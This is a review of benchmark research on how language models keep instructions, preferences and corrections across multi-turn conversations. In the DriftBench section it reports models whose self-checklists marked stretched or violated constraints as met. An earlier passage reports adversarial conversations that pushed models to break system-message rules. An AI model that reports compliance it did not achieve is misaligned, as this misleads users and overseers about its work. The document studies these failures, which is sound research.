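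The type of instruction also matters, as models in Myung's tests kept track of a revised restaurant booking much better than they kept to a five-sentence limit. In the booking test, models had to extract the date, time and party size after the user had changed their mind or mentioned someone else's reservation. Accuracy was 79% to 89% after a conversation, compared with 92% to 100% when the user made the request in one message. One possible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that the final question is directly about the booking details, while a request for a long explanation contains no reminder of the sentence limit.

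The user's intent can matter far more than the number of turns. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on company policies in the system message, using 1,100 rules about what an assistant must not do. When a single message asked for something forbidden, the models broke the rule in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases. When the same kind of request followed two to four permitted ones, the rate barely changed for five models but doubled from 3.9% to 7.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In conversations designed to make the model break the rule, failure rates were 25% to 84%.

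The adversarial figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it counts a rule as broken if the model broke it in any of five conversations of up to seven turns each. That gives a model up to 35 chances to fail. But if GPT-4o had an independent 0.2% chance of failing each time, it would have broken only about 7% of the rules, and it broke 25%. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed only moderately with human graders on a small sample of these conversations.

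### Number of constraints

Many tests add constraints as the conversation goes on, so accuracy may fall only because later replies have more requirements to meet. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024), one of the first multi-turn tests of instruction following, has this problem. It extended IFEval's prompts to three turns and translated them, producing 4,501 conversations in eight languages. All 14 models tested failed more often with each turn, and error rates were generally higher in Hindi, Russian and Chinese. The best model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, according to the summary in *Hy-MultiTurn*.

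Multi-IF's conversations add instructions at each turn, so the third reply must satisfy more of them than the first. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that accuracy falls as the number of instructions grows, whether they accumulate over several turns or all appear in a single message. Multi-IF's decline is therefore not good evidence that the conversation itself makes models worse at following instructions.

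SysBench, also from 2024, avoids this problem by putting the lasting rules in the system message before the conversation starts. It has 500 system messages, each followed by five user messages, according to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024). In some conversations the user's questions are independent, and in others they build on earlier replies. GPT-4o completed an average of 54.4% of a session before its first failure. If failures were independent and equally likely at every turn, the expected average would be about 48%. The score could be higher because failures cluster in certain sessions or because they tend to come late, so we can't tell from it whether Qin and colleagues found a decline.

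ComplexIF has the clearest results on how the number of constraints affects performance. The pass rate on program-checked tasks fell by more than 60% between one constraint and three, yet the share of individual constraints that models satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%. Each added constraint gave the model another chance to fail without making the others harder to follow.

Requirements that need a judge, such as a tone or an intended audience, showed the same pattern. Models met 90.6% of these individually. They passed 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Reasoning before answering helped with the program-checked constraints, raising the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check that it has met them.

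This arithmetic can explain much of the difference between SEQUOR's first two conditions. Suppose accuracy on a single constraint falls from 80% to 54%, a drop of 26 points. If three constraints each followed that pattern independently, the chance of satisfying all three would fall from 51% to 16%, a drop of about 35 points. Canaverde and colleagues measured an average drop of 38 points with three constraints. The 80% starting figure is only an illustration, but the drop can be larger with three constraints even if they don't interfere with one another.

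SEQUOR's largest drop, 63 points, is also the hardest to interpret because it compares a first reply with one constraint to a last reply with three. The judge's errors alone would also lower a perfect model's score by about 19 points.

### Order of arrival

The number of constraints does not fully explain that 63-point fall. By turn 21, sessions in which the user adds a constraint every ten turns have three active constraints, the same as sessions that started with three. From then on, accuracy is lower in the sessions where the constraints were added one at a time. When the user adds one every five turns, the same reversal happens at turn 11, when the third constraint is added.

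Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. The model's own replies could also be responsible. When the third constraint arrives at turn 21, the context contains 20 replies written without it, and half of those also predate the second. A model that imitates its recent replies will tend to leave out the new constraint. If the user instead gives all three constraints at the start, a compliant early reply gives the model a good example to copy.

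SEQUOR can't distinguish between these explanations because it never changes the earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same. ComplexIF gives some indirect support to the second. When the models it tested continued from a strong model's replies, they followed early constraints as well as they followed recent ones. We would expect this if poor earlier replies cause much of the problem, but the conversations were also much shorter than SEQUOR's.

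Spreading information over several turns can also lower accuracy on tasks that don't involve style or format. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, all five models scored 14 to 22 points lower when the details of a task arrived gradually than when one message contained everything. The models that did best with a single message did not always lose the least.

### Context limits and distance

When a conversation grew too long for a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest text. In a single-constraint session, this could remove the only message that contained the constraint.

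This may have happened to GPT-oss-120B, which lost 35.5 points and wrote far more than the other models. Its single-constraint conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied a lot in length, while most of the models had context windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points with conversations that averaged only 31,000 tokens, so a full context window probably doesn't explain its drop.

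The mixed condition is a better check because the user gives every active constraint within the previous 15 turns, so dropping the oldest text should not remove any of them. Accuracy still fell by an average of 27 points. Context limits may lower some individual scores, but they can't explain the general decline.

An instruction's distance from the response can matter even when the instruction is still in the context window. *MMMT-IF* (2024) tested this with conversations about images. Three leading models of the time followed 81% of the instructions at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20. The researchers scored each instruction separately, so the share does not fall automatically as instructions accumulate. When they repeated all the instructions at the end of the input, the share rose by an average of 22.3 points. The people who wrote the reference answers followed 94% of the instructions.

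*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, describes a similar result from the MT-Eval benchmark, where models did worse the further back the relevant part of the conversation was.

Reminders can help even if they do not repeat the instruction. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, which tests whether models act on preferences that a user mentioned earlier. For example, a user who said they dislike jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 preference-question pairs and expresses each preference in three ways, one direct and two indirect. The researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from other people's conversations between the preference and the question. A judge then checked whether the answer respected the preference and was still helpful.

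According to the abstract, accuracy fell below 10% after ten turns for most models. The detailed results are slightly better for preferences the user stated directly, at 10% to 17% for the six main models. For preferences the user only implied, accuracy was 6% to 11%. Zhao and colleagues also tested stronger models on one topic, restaurants for travellers. In some runs, they added a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without saying what those were.

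| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

After ten turns, GPT-4o could evidently find and use the preference, but it rarely did so without a reminder. After 300 turns, a reminder was no longer enough for most models, so the intervening turns must have made the preference harder to find or apply. OpenAI's o1-preview was the exception, with the same accuracy at both lengths when it had a reminder.

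PrefEval's low scores are not a good estimate of how often models disobey instructions. "I don't like jazz" does not tell the model to do anything, and the model has to recognise later that it is relevant. Zhao and colleagues also wrote the questions so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. A user who wrote "never recommend jazz venues" might get better results.

In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when the user also stated preferences on other topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra preferences drew the model's attention to all of them. This seems to conflict with the idea that more requirements make a model less reliable, but they scored only the first preference. The result therefore fits with ComplexIF's finding that extra constraints lower the chance of a perfect reply without making each one harder to follow.

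### Newer models

SEQUOR may overstate the problem for the strongest current systems, because it tested mostly open models and only one proprietary model. Its highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, came last of 22 model configurations in *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026). This suggests that SEQUOR did not include a model close to the frontier, although the benchmarks differ in language and in what they require of models, and *Hy-MultiTurn* ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite without extended reasoning.

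*Hy-MultiTurn* has 209 tasks in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long. Each task ends with one question, and the researchers scored only the reply to it. They ran every configuration three times. The table gives the highest and lowest scores on the six kinds of task, with partial credit.

| What the model has to do | Turns | Best score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a fact the user mentioned in passing | 26–60 | 71.2% (GPT-5.5) | 19.2% |
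| Follow many accumulated and revised rules | 21–62 | 87.4% (GPT-5.4) | 58.4% |
| Use the latest values after repeated changes | 25–76 | 90.0% (Grok 4.5) | 19.6% |
| Pick out objects that meet several conditions | 22–55 | 95.2% (Grok 4.5) | 44.4% |
| Hold off from acting until certain conditions are met | 12–15 | 64.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 49.8% |
| Work out what a brief final question refers to | 18–21 | 78.0% (Grok 4.5) | 20.8% |

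The shortest conversations produced the lowest top score, which is further evidence that length is not the main source of difficulty. However, the scoring rules affect this comparison. The three kinds of task with the lowest top scores, which cover passing remarks, holding off and brief questions, are also the only ones where a wrong central conclusion reduces the whole score to zero. On the other three, a model can make a serious mistake and still get most of the credit.

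The results show that strong models from 2026 can still miss things from early in a conversation. Grok 4.5 came second overall but scored only 48.9% on facts mentioned in passing. It could also fail when it remembered the relevant facts. In one task, it recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, yet it recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of all five model families tested with and without it by 7 to 14 points, but it helped least on the tasks about holding off.

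These scores can't show how quickly a model's performance declines, because each task has only one length. The researchers kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, chosen partly for difficulty, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The researchers' audit of real conversations gives a better idea of whether the problem matters outside benchmarks. With help from a language model, they labelled the most serious failure in each of 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, drawn from a pool already flagged as likely to contain a problem. They found a substantive failure in 1,354 conversations, and 643 of those failures, or 47.5%, were of the six kinds in the table. The most common of the six was failing to carry out accumulated requirements precisely. Because the pool was filtered, the audit doesn't show how often such failures happen across all conversations.

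None of these tests of lasting instructions includes a model released in autumn 2026. *Hy-MultiTurn* collected its results between May and July. ComplexIF appeared in November, but its two top-scoring models were already available for *Hy-MultiTurn*'s tests. It is therefore unknown how much the newest models decline over a 50-turn session.

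## When a model breaks a rule, has it forgotten the rule?

When a model breaks an instruction from 40 turns ago, the instruction may have dropped out of the context, or it may still be there but not affect the reply. Per-turn accuracy does not distinguish between the two cases. Canaverde and colleagues suspected that models have trouble retaining earlier constraints, but SEQUOR does not test whether a model can state its constraints.

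DriftBench, which Kruthof introduced in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), tests whether models still remember the rules they break. During the session, a probe prompts the model to restate its rules, and a judge later checks whether the model's work follows them. The models restated the rules almost perfectly, but most still broke or bent at least one rule in a large share of sessions.

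### DriftBench

The task is to plan a piece of research. The 38 briefs come from 24 fields, and each contains a research question, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. In one brief, the question is whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the size of measles outbreaks. One constraint is to exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and one banned move is adding a simulation of how the disease spreads. Kruthof wrote the constraints so that a reader could check them against the text of a proposal.

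A system message tells the model to track the hard constraints and to refuse any change that would break one. Seven models worked on every brief twice under each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the user sends | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | The brief, with a request for a full proposal | 1 |
| Neutral | The brief, "Continue" four times, then a request for the final proposal | 6 |
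| Pressure | The brief, four requests to improve the proposal, then a request for the final proposal | 6 |
| Pressure with checkpoints | The same as under pressure, plus a request to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4 | 8 |

In the pressure condition, the user asks for more novelty, then a clearer mechanism, then one more component, and then a tighter causal story. The user never tells the model to break a rule in these messages. Twelve of the 2,128 planned runs failed, which leaves 2,116 for analysis.

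### The restatement probe

Kruthof combines the probe and the judge's score into a "knows-but-violates" rate:

1. After each of turns 1 to 5, a probe on a copy of the session asks the model to reproduce the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves word for word.
2. The tester calculates recall at turn 5 as the share of hard constraints and banned moves that the model reproduced. A run counts as "knowing" the rules if recall is at least 0.8.
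3. A judge scores the final proposal, at turn 6, from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means that the proposal fully and explicitly respects every hard constraint. A score of 3 means that it stretches one constraint or handles it ambiguously, and lower scores mean that it clearly violates at least one.
4. The run counts as "knows but violates" if it passes the recall test and scores below 4. The rate is the share of pressure runs that meet both conditions.

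Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's work on the measles brief is one of the counted cases. The model's final proposal excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, although the threshold in the brief was 10,000, and its checklist marked the constraint as met. When asked for the rules in the turn-5 probe, the model correctly gave the figure as 10,000.

The label simplifies this case. The model wrote 1,000 in its first reply, before the user applied any pressure, and repeated the figure in every later checklist and in the probes at turns 2 and 4. Recall on those probes was still 0.89 because the other eight items were right, so a model can pass the recall test while misstating the rule it breaks. This rarely matters in practice, because recall at turn 5 was nearly perfect.

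### Recall and adherence

The turn-5 probes had an average recall of 97.3%. The shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers hit a length limit. Its recall rose to 100% when Kruthof raised the limit. Every complete probe passed the 0.8 cut-off, so the recall test excluded nothing, and the knows-but-violates rate is in effect the share of pressure runs that scored below 4.

That share varied widely between models. The table shows it as scored by the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, next to the share of single replies that also scored below 4. The single-reply share can be calculated from the average scores in the paper. The last column comes from a separate check of each constraint by the same judge.

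| Model | Single replies below 4 | Knows-but-violates rate under pressure | Constraints not fully met under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 15.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 55.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 75.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38% | 76.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 93.4% | 15.2% |

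The rates under pressure should be compared with those in the single-reply column. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate under pressure, but it already fell short in more than half of its single replies. Sonnet 4.6 usually followed the brief in a single reply but usually failed to after six turns of pressure, so the session made far more difference to it than to Llama. GPT-5.4 hardly changed. In a small follow-up with coding tasks, Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 pressure runs (80%), but this was not a sign of drift because it also fell short in 19 of 20 single replies.

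Most of the counted cases are also mild. The main judge gave 91.1% of them a score of 3, meaning that the proposal stretched a constraint without plainly violating it. A run counts if even one of its eight constraints is stretched, so Sonnet 4.6 could fall short in 75% of runs while fully meeting about 94% of the individual constraints. The main judge may be too lenient, since a second judge gave every model a higher rate and human raters found more outright violations.

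Failure rates also varied by type of constraint. Under pressure, the five commercial models failed to fully meet 25.7% of limits on resources such as budgets, but only 3.6% of prohibitions. The benchmark had only seven resource limits, so the first figure is imprecise. Still, a higher rate for these limits makes sense, because the user kept asking for additions, and a proposal that gains a component at every turn will eventually strain its budget. Proposals written under pressure contained 14.6 methodological elements on average, compared with 9.7 in single replies.

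### Early onset

If forgetting were the cause, we would expect adherence to get steadily worse as the brief got further back in the conversation. Kruthof had the main judge score every turn for two of the models. Flash-Lite fell short in 42.1% of its replies at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. Most of the increase therefore came at the first request for improvement, when the brief was only one turn back. GPT-5.4 fell short in at most 21.1% of its replies at any turn.

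Extra turns without pressure did not have this effect. In Kruthof's figures for all four conditions, where GPT-5.4 judges Sonnet 4.6 and Opus judges the rest, 33.2% of single replies scored below 4, compared with 31.3% of neutral runs and 53.2% of pressure runs. The user's requests mattered more than the number of turns, at least over six turns. SEQUOR's slower decline over 50 turns may have a different cause, because its users ask unrelated questions and never push against the rule.

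### Checkpoints and reminders

The checkpoints test forgetting in another way. After turns 2 and 4, the user asks the model to go back over the brief, which puts the rules into the recent part of the conversation. If the model was breaking rules because it had forgotten them, it should break fewer after a checkpoint.

It helped some models. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 98.7% to 86.8%, as judged by GPT-5.4. Sonnet's improvement was larger among runs whose final reply was not cut short. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell only from 93.4% to 92.1% and Flash-Lite's from 76.3% to 72.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 25.0%.

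More specific warnings worked better for one model. In a separate run, GPT-5.4-mini read each reply and, when it found a clear violation, inserted a warning that named the broken constraint. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%. The three other models that Kruthof tested this way did not clearly improve.

Reminders were much more effective in Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), which used single prompts instead of sessions. Mittal added other tasks to prompts that had a checkable formatting rule, such as writing in capitals. With five arithmetic problems added, Llama 3.3 70B's compliance fell from 88.9% to 70.4%, although the rule was in the same message. Compliance was 98.1% when the rule was under a heading at the top and the prompt ended with a reminder. The version with the reminder also left out the original writing task, so part of the gain may come from an easier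 prompt.

Even allowing for that, the same model responded very differently to reminders in the two studies. One plausible reason is that a model that notices a formatting rule can obey it and still solve the arithmetic problems. In DriftBench, obeying a budget limit may mean adding less than the user has just asked for, and a reminder does not remove that conflict.

Mittal also found that rules about the end of a reply were the easiest to break. When the prompt also contained an arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while all three models avoided forbidden words. Mittal used only six prompts per type of rule, but prohibitions also held up best in DriftBench. A model can obey a ban by writing as usual, but to add a closing phrase it has to do something specific after a long stretch of other work.

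### Self-checklists

DriftBench required models to end each reply with a checklist of the constraints. They had both the brief and their own proposal in context when they filled it in. Kruthof examined 282 cases, from runs with pressure or checkpoints, in which a judge found that one of the five commercial models had stretched or violated a constraint. The constraint appeared in the model's final checklist in up to 229 of them. The model never flagged a problem in these checklists. It marked the constraint as met in 223, sometimes with a hedge, and gave no verdict in the other six.

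The checklists also flagged none of the 4,052 satisfied constraints they listed. A checklist that approves everything can't show whether the proposal complies, and a user who reads only the checklist will be falsely reassured. Only two of the 282 cases had a final message in which the model said it was relaxing a constraint to meet the user's latest request.

Some of these cases may be disagreements about borderline constraints. The judges rated only 14 of the 282 as clear violations. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 50 of the cases without the original verdicts, and it classed 6 as departures from the constraint, 19 as compliant and 25 as unclear. For example, a proposal might list its cost as below the limit without giving a breakdown. The checklist then can't be verified, which is a lesser fault than being wrong.

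### What the probe measures

The full brief stays in the context throughout a DriftBench session, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. A model only needs to copy a passage from a few turns back to answer the probe. High recall therefore shows that the rules were available to the model when it broke them, but not that the model would still find them after 50 turns, which Kruthof does not claim.

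"Knows" also overstates what the probe establishes. The probe mentions the hard constraints and asks for them directly, while a request for more novelty does neither. A model might recall the rules easily when asked but make little use of them otherwise. The effect of short reminders in PrefEval fits this explanation.

Attention, the process models use to draw on earlier text, may explain this middle state between remembering and forgetting. Every new token competes for attention, and *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of how this can weaken a prompt's influence while the prompt is still in the context. When the researchers increased attention to the instruction, models followed it more closely but also started to echo its wording. In multi-turn conversations, the improvement was only a trend. This mechanism does not explain Flash-Lite's sudden drop at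 turn 2 well, since little text had accumulated by then.

A simpler explanation for that drop is that the model follows the latest request. When a user asks for one more component, the model may treat the request as a sign that the user now cares more about novelty than about a limit in the original brief. That could be a reasonable reading in ordinary conversation, but it is a mistake in DriftBench because the system message includes an instruction to refuse changes that break a hard constraint.

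Kruthof accepts that this may be part of the effect but argues that it can't be all of it, because models given identical prompts had such different rates. But models may also differ in how readily they prioritize the latest message, which weakens that argument. The content of the request does matter for Flash-Lite. Its rate was 50.0% when the user asked for more rigour instead of more novelty, compared with 82.9% for the usual messages at the same sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness).

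### Kawada's DRIFT-Bench

A separate benchmark with almost the same name appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open models on 816 puzzles about scheduling events, seating guests and matching people to attributes. Each puzzle lasts four to ten turns. In each turn, the user adds one to three constraints and the model has to return a complete solution. A solver, a program that can determine whether a set of constraints has a solution, checks the result.

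The test system also keeps a ledger, a running list of the constraints it has extracted from the conversation. Kawada uses it to separate two kinds of failure. In a contradiction, no answer can satisfy every constraint in the ledger. In what the paper calls satisfiable drift, the constraints are consistent but the model's answer violates at least one of them. In one puzzle, for instance, the user puts Karen in seat 3 at turn 1, and by turn 4 the model has moved her to seat 4.

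One of the four methods Kawada compared gave the model up to two more attempts after an error, with a message describing the kind of problem. This raised accuracy for every model. Of the remaining errors, 98% to 100% were satisfiable drift. Kawada concludes that models "stop contradicting themselves but keep forgetting prior commitments".

The first half of that conclusion follows largely from the design. Kawada generated the puzzles so that the user's constraints always had a solution, so a ledger that records them correctly cannot contradict itself. Contradictions were rare even before the retries had finished. Across the four models, the system detected 219 contradictory ledgers, compared with more than 34,000 answers that conflicted with a consistent ledger.

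The evidence for forgetting is weaker still, because Kawada never asked the models to restate the constraints. The ledger also includes constraints from the current turn, so breaking a rule the user has just given can count as "drift". Qwen3-8B got 28% of the puzzles wrong at turn 1 even with retries, when there were no earlier commitments to forget. Those failures account for roughly 230 of its 3,970 remaining errors, and some errors in later turns must also have broken only new constraints.

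Accuracy fell steeply over the session. With retries, gpt-oss-120b went from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. But the growing number of constraints could explain most of the decline without any forgetting. If each turn's new constraints were as hard to meet as the first turn's, and failures were independent, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at turn 10 would be 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. For Qwen3-8B, which started at 72%, the same calculation gives 4%, and its measured accuracy was 6%.

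Differences between the puzzles also suggest that the models had trouble finding solutions. With retries, gpt-oss-120b solved 87.2% of scheduling turns and 36.3% of seating turns, although the scheduling puzzles ended with slightly more constraints on average. If forgotten constraints were the main problem, seating should not have been so much harder. A model can remember every rule and still fail to work out who sits where. That kind of failure is much less likely to explain why a model writes "Mr Osei" instead of "Dr Osei".

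### Lost and unused information

One way to tell whether a model lost a rule or ignored it is to check exactly what it received. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) did this for 100 failed replies produced with MindMem, a memory system that selects earlier information to show the model during long role-play conversations. In 36 of the replies, the necessary information never reached the model, and in the other 64 the model received it but did not use it. The sample was chosen to focus on failures to use information, so the split is not an estimate for chat models in general.

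DriftBench can only detect the second kind, because its conversations fit in the context window. Other work has also found that models can have a rule and still not obey it. In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), coding agents given a full list of a user's past preferences satisfied only 55.0% of the checks. In *StateWise*, a small model learned to list the current rules correctly on 92% of turns, but it still followed rules that the user had withdrawn.

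## Does a user's correction last?

Language models usually accept a correction, but they often fail to act on it later. They are less likely to follow it after a few unrelated turns, and even less likely when it applies to a new task. It has no effect in a new session unless software has saved it.

The change from "Mr Osei" to "Dr Osei" can fail at any of four stages.

| Stage | Success on the Osei email |
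|---|---|
| Accepting the correction | The model agrees to write "Dr Osei" |
| Applying it at once | The next draft opens with "Dear Dr Osei" |
| Applying it after other turns | A draft that follows several unrelated questions still opens with "Dear Dr Osei" |
| Applying it to a new case | An invitation to the same person also opens with "Dear Dr Osei" |

A model that apologises and then writes "Dear Mr Osei" again has passed only the first stage. The last two stages can coincide if the user asks for the invitation straight after the correction, but the request may also come twenty turns later. Most benchmarks cover only one or two of the stages, so a high score for handling corrections may reflect different abilities on different benchmarks.

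### Acceptance and later use

*RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) measures separately whether a model accepts a correction and whether it applies the correction later. In the email test, the model writes an email and the tester picks a correction that the draft doesn't already satisfy. Each correction applies to one kind of email and specifies a greeting, signature, language, subject line or number of paragraphs. For example, one correction is to sign emails to friends with "May the force be with you, David".

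After the model has replied to the correction, the user asks for another email. A repeated query has the same wording as the first request, while a new query asks for a different email of the same kind. Either one comes straight away or after three unrelated exchanges. Yan and colleagues report two measures:

- Feedback acceptance is the share of conversations in which the model's reply to the correction agrees to it. GPT-4 acts as the judge.
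- Response rate is the share of later replies that satisfy the correction. For emails, a checker decides this by matching text.

With one correction and one later query in each of N conversations, the second measure is

response rate = (1/N) × Σ VᵢRᵢ

Here Vᵢ is 1 if the correction applies to the query in conversation *i*, and Rᵢ is 1 if the reply satisfies the correction. Each is 0 otherwise. Because of Vᵢ, a model gets no credit for putting David's signature on a work email, to which the correction doesn't apply.

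The table shows the email results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Accepts the correction | Repeated query, at once | Repeated query, after three exchanges | New query, at once | New query, after three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 59% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 68% | 39% | 54% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92% | 47% | 30% | 50% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 42% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

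These models are long out of date, but the results show why each stage needs its own score. GPT-3.5 accepted almost as many corrections as GPT-4 but applied far fewer. Each percentage comes from 100 conversations, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but GPT-4's drops of 22 points on repeated queries and 28 points on new ones are too large to be chance.

New emails are probably harder because the model has to infer that the correction applies to them. When a query is repeated, the context may also contain a corrected draft that the model can copy.

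Models that accepted more corrections also tended to apply more of them. Across the seven models, the correlation was 0.68 for emails and 0.92 in a question-answering test, where the corrections were deliberately false and some models rejected most of them. The acceptance scores are less reliable than the response rates, because GPT-4's labels matched human labels on only 80% of 100 sampled replies. That sample came from the question-answering test, where it may be harder to tell whether a model has agreed.

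Yan and colleagues also tried reminding models of earlier corrections. A small classifier found the correction that applied to the current query, and the test program placed it directly before the query. In question-answering conversations with several corrections, this raised the response rate of Mistral 7B from 12.9% to 68.8%. Asking the model to repeat the correction before answering raised it further, to 74.2%. But in translation, two Llama 2 models did slightly worse when they had to repeat the correction than when they only saw it again. Most of the benefit came from placing the correction next to the query. Short reminders had a similar effect in PrefEval.

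### Corrections for one answer and for lasting use

The corrections in RefuteBench come from templates and all read like standing instructions, but real users often want a change to one text only. *RefuteBench 2.0* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between transient corrections, which apply to the current text, and persistent ones, which should also apply later. For example, "Make this translation more formal" is transient, and "use formal language in all my translations" is persistent.

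They also replaced the templates with a simulated critic. Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to be vague, abstract and emotional, reads each draft and objects to its wording or style. GPT-4o was unsuitable because it stayed polite. Two annotators gave the critic's first corrections an average of 4.08 out of 5 for sounding human, compared with 2.36 for the old templates. As with other simulated users, the critic sends different messages to different models, which makes the models harder to rank.

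OpenAI's o1-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it followed a correction. On a sample of 100 translations, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.79, close to the 0.84 between the two humans. The table shows two of the six models' results on persistent corrections, before and after three unrelated queries.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.69 → 4.04 | 4.83 → 4.71 |
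| Summarisation | 4.77 → 3.53 | 4.73 → 4.13 |
| Writing | 4.82 → 4.16 | 4.73 → 4.08 |

All six models scored lower on all three tasks after the three unrelated queries. But the first score in each pair is for the reply to the correction itself, while the second is for the reply when the user repeats the original request without mentioning the correction. Some of the drop could therefore come from the missing reminder rather than the queries in between. The original RefuteBench avoided this problem by asking the same question with and without a delay. RefuteBench 2.0 also doesn't test corrections on new cases, because the final request is always the original one.

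To test transient corrections, the critic objects to the same text three times in a row. In translation, GPT-4o's score for following the first correction fell from 4.76 to 4.32 after two more corrections, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 4.83 to 3.90.

Fidelity to the original task fell much further. The judge scored how well the text fulfilled the user's first request, before any corrections and again after three corrections. GPT-4o's score on translation fell from 4.93 to 2.73.

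| Model | Translation | Summarisation | Fall in translation | Fall in summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.93 → 2.73 | 4.83 → 2.56 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.57 → 2.27 | 4.82 → 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.05 → 2.35 | 4.20 → 2.10 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.61 → 2.58 | 4.77 → 2.57 | 2.03 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.49 → 2.35 | 4.77 → 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.64 → 1.95 | 4.75 → 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.84 |

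The falls in this table are recalculated from the scores. The paper appears to have swapped the differences for Mixtral and Llama in both tasks, so it lists a fall of 1.69 for Mixtral's translations and 0.70 for Llama's. Its differences for the writing task are correct. Mixtral's first translations were already poor, so its small fall in translation is not a sign of stability.

Yan and colleagues attribute the loss of fidelity to models paying too much attention to the latest correction, but the critic's demands are probably also responsible. In one example, after a request for more of an atmosphere of terrifying alien thoughts in a translation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added an abyss and a dance of death that were not in the source. In another, a summary grew from 120 words to 202, making it longer than the 171-word text it summarized. These are poor responses to the first request, but a user who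 asks for more atmosphere is no longer asking for a plain translation. Without a reference answer that satisfies both the task and the corrections, it isn't clear how high a perfect model could score.

### Repairs by newer models

Recent models usually fix a definite error when the user says what is wrong, but a complaint without that detail can be worse than no feedback. In one of the four sets of results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 79.6% of the time when the user said only that the reply was wrong, and 84.8% of the time with no feedback.

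Failures in everyday use are harder to repair. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests from users who had been unhappy with a Chinese assistant's reply. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered the same requests. A judge trained on real users' choices found 42.9% of the new replies satisfactory.

| What was wrong with the old reply | New replies judged satisfactory |
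|---|---|
| Factual error | 54.8% |
| Misread intent | 53.1% |
| Too long | 32.8% |
| Poor formatting | 32.4% |

Length and formatting accounted for 34.7% of the cases and factual errors for only 6.8%, so the models were worst at some of the most common problems. The figures may slightly overstate this weakness, because the judge was also least accurate on style. When two replies differed in how well they matched the user's preferred style, the judge chose the user's preferred reply 62% of the time, or 76% if it also had a profile of the user. When they differed in how well they recognised the user's situation, it was right 86.5% of the time.

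The repair rates in UXBench Pro are best read as a measure of how often newer models avoid an older model's mistake. Only 11.5% of the cases contained an explicit complaint in words, and many users had just pressed a dislike button, so a repair is not necessarily a response to a correction. The rates also don't cover later turns, because the judge scores one new reply.

Even an explicit correction can fail several times in a row. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. The session scored 10 out of 100 for success. SWE-chat separates corrections, which redirect the agent or supply missing information, from rejections of its work and from reports that something is broken. A failure report often leaves the agent to find the cause, so a test that treats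 all three as corrections would mix easy repairs with hard ones.

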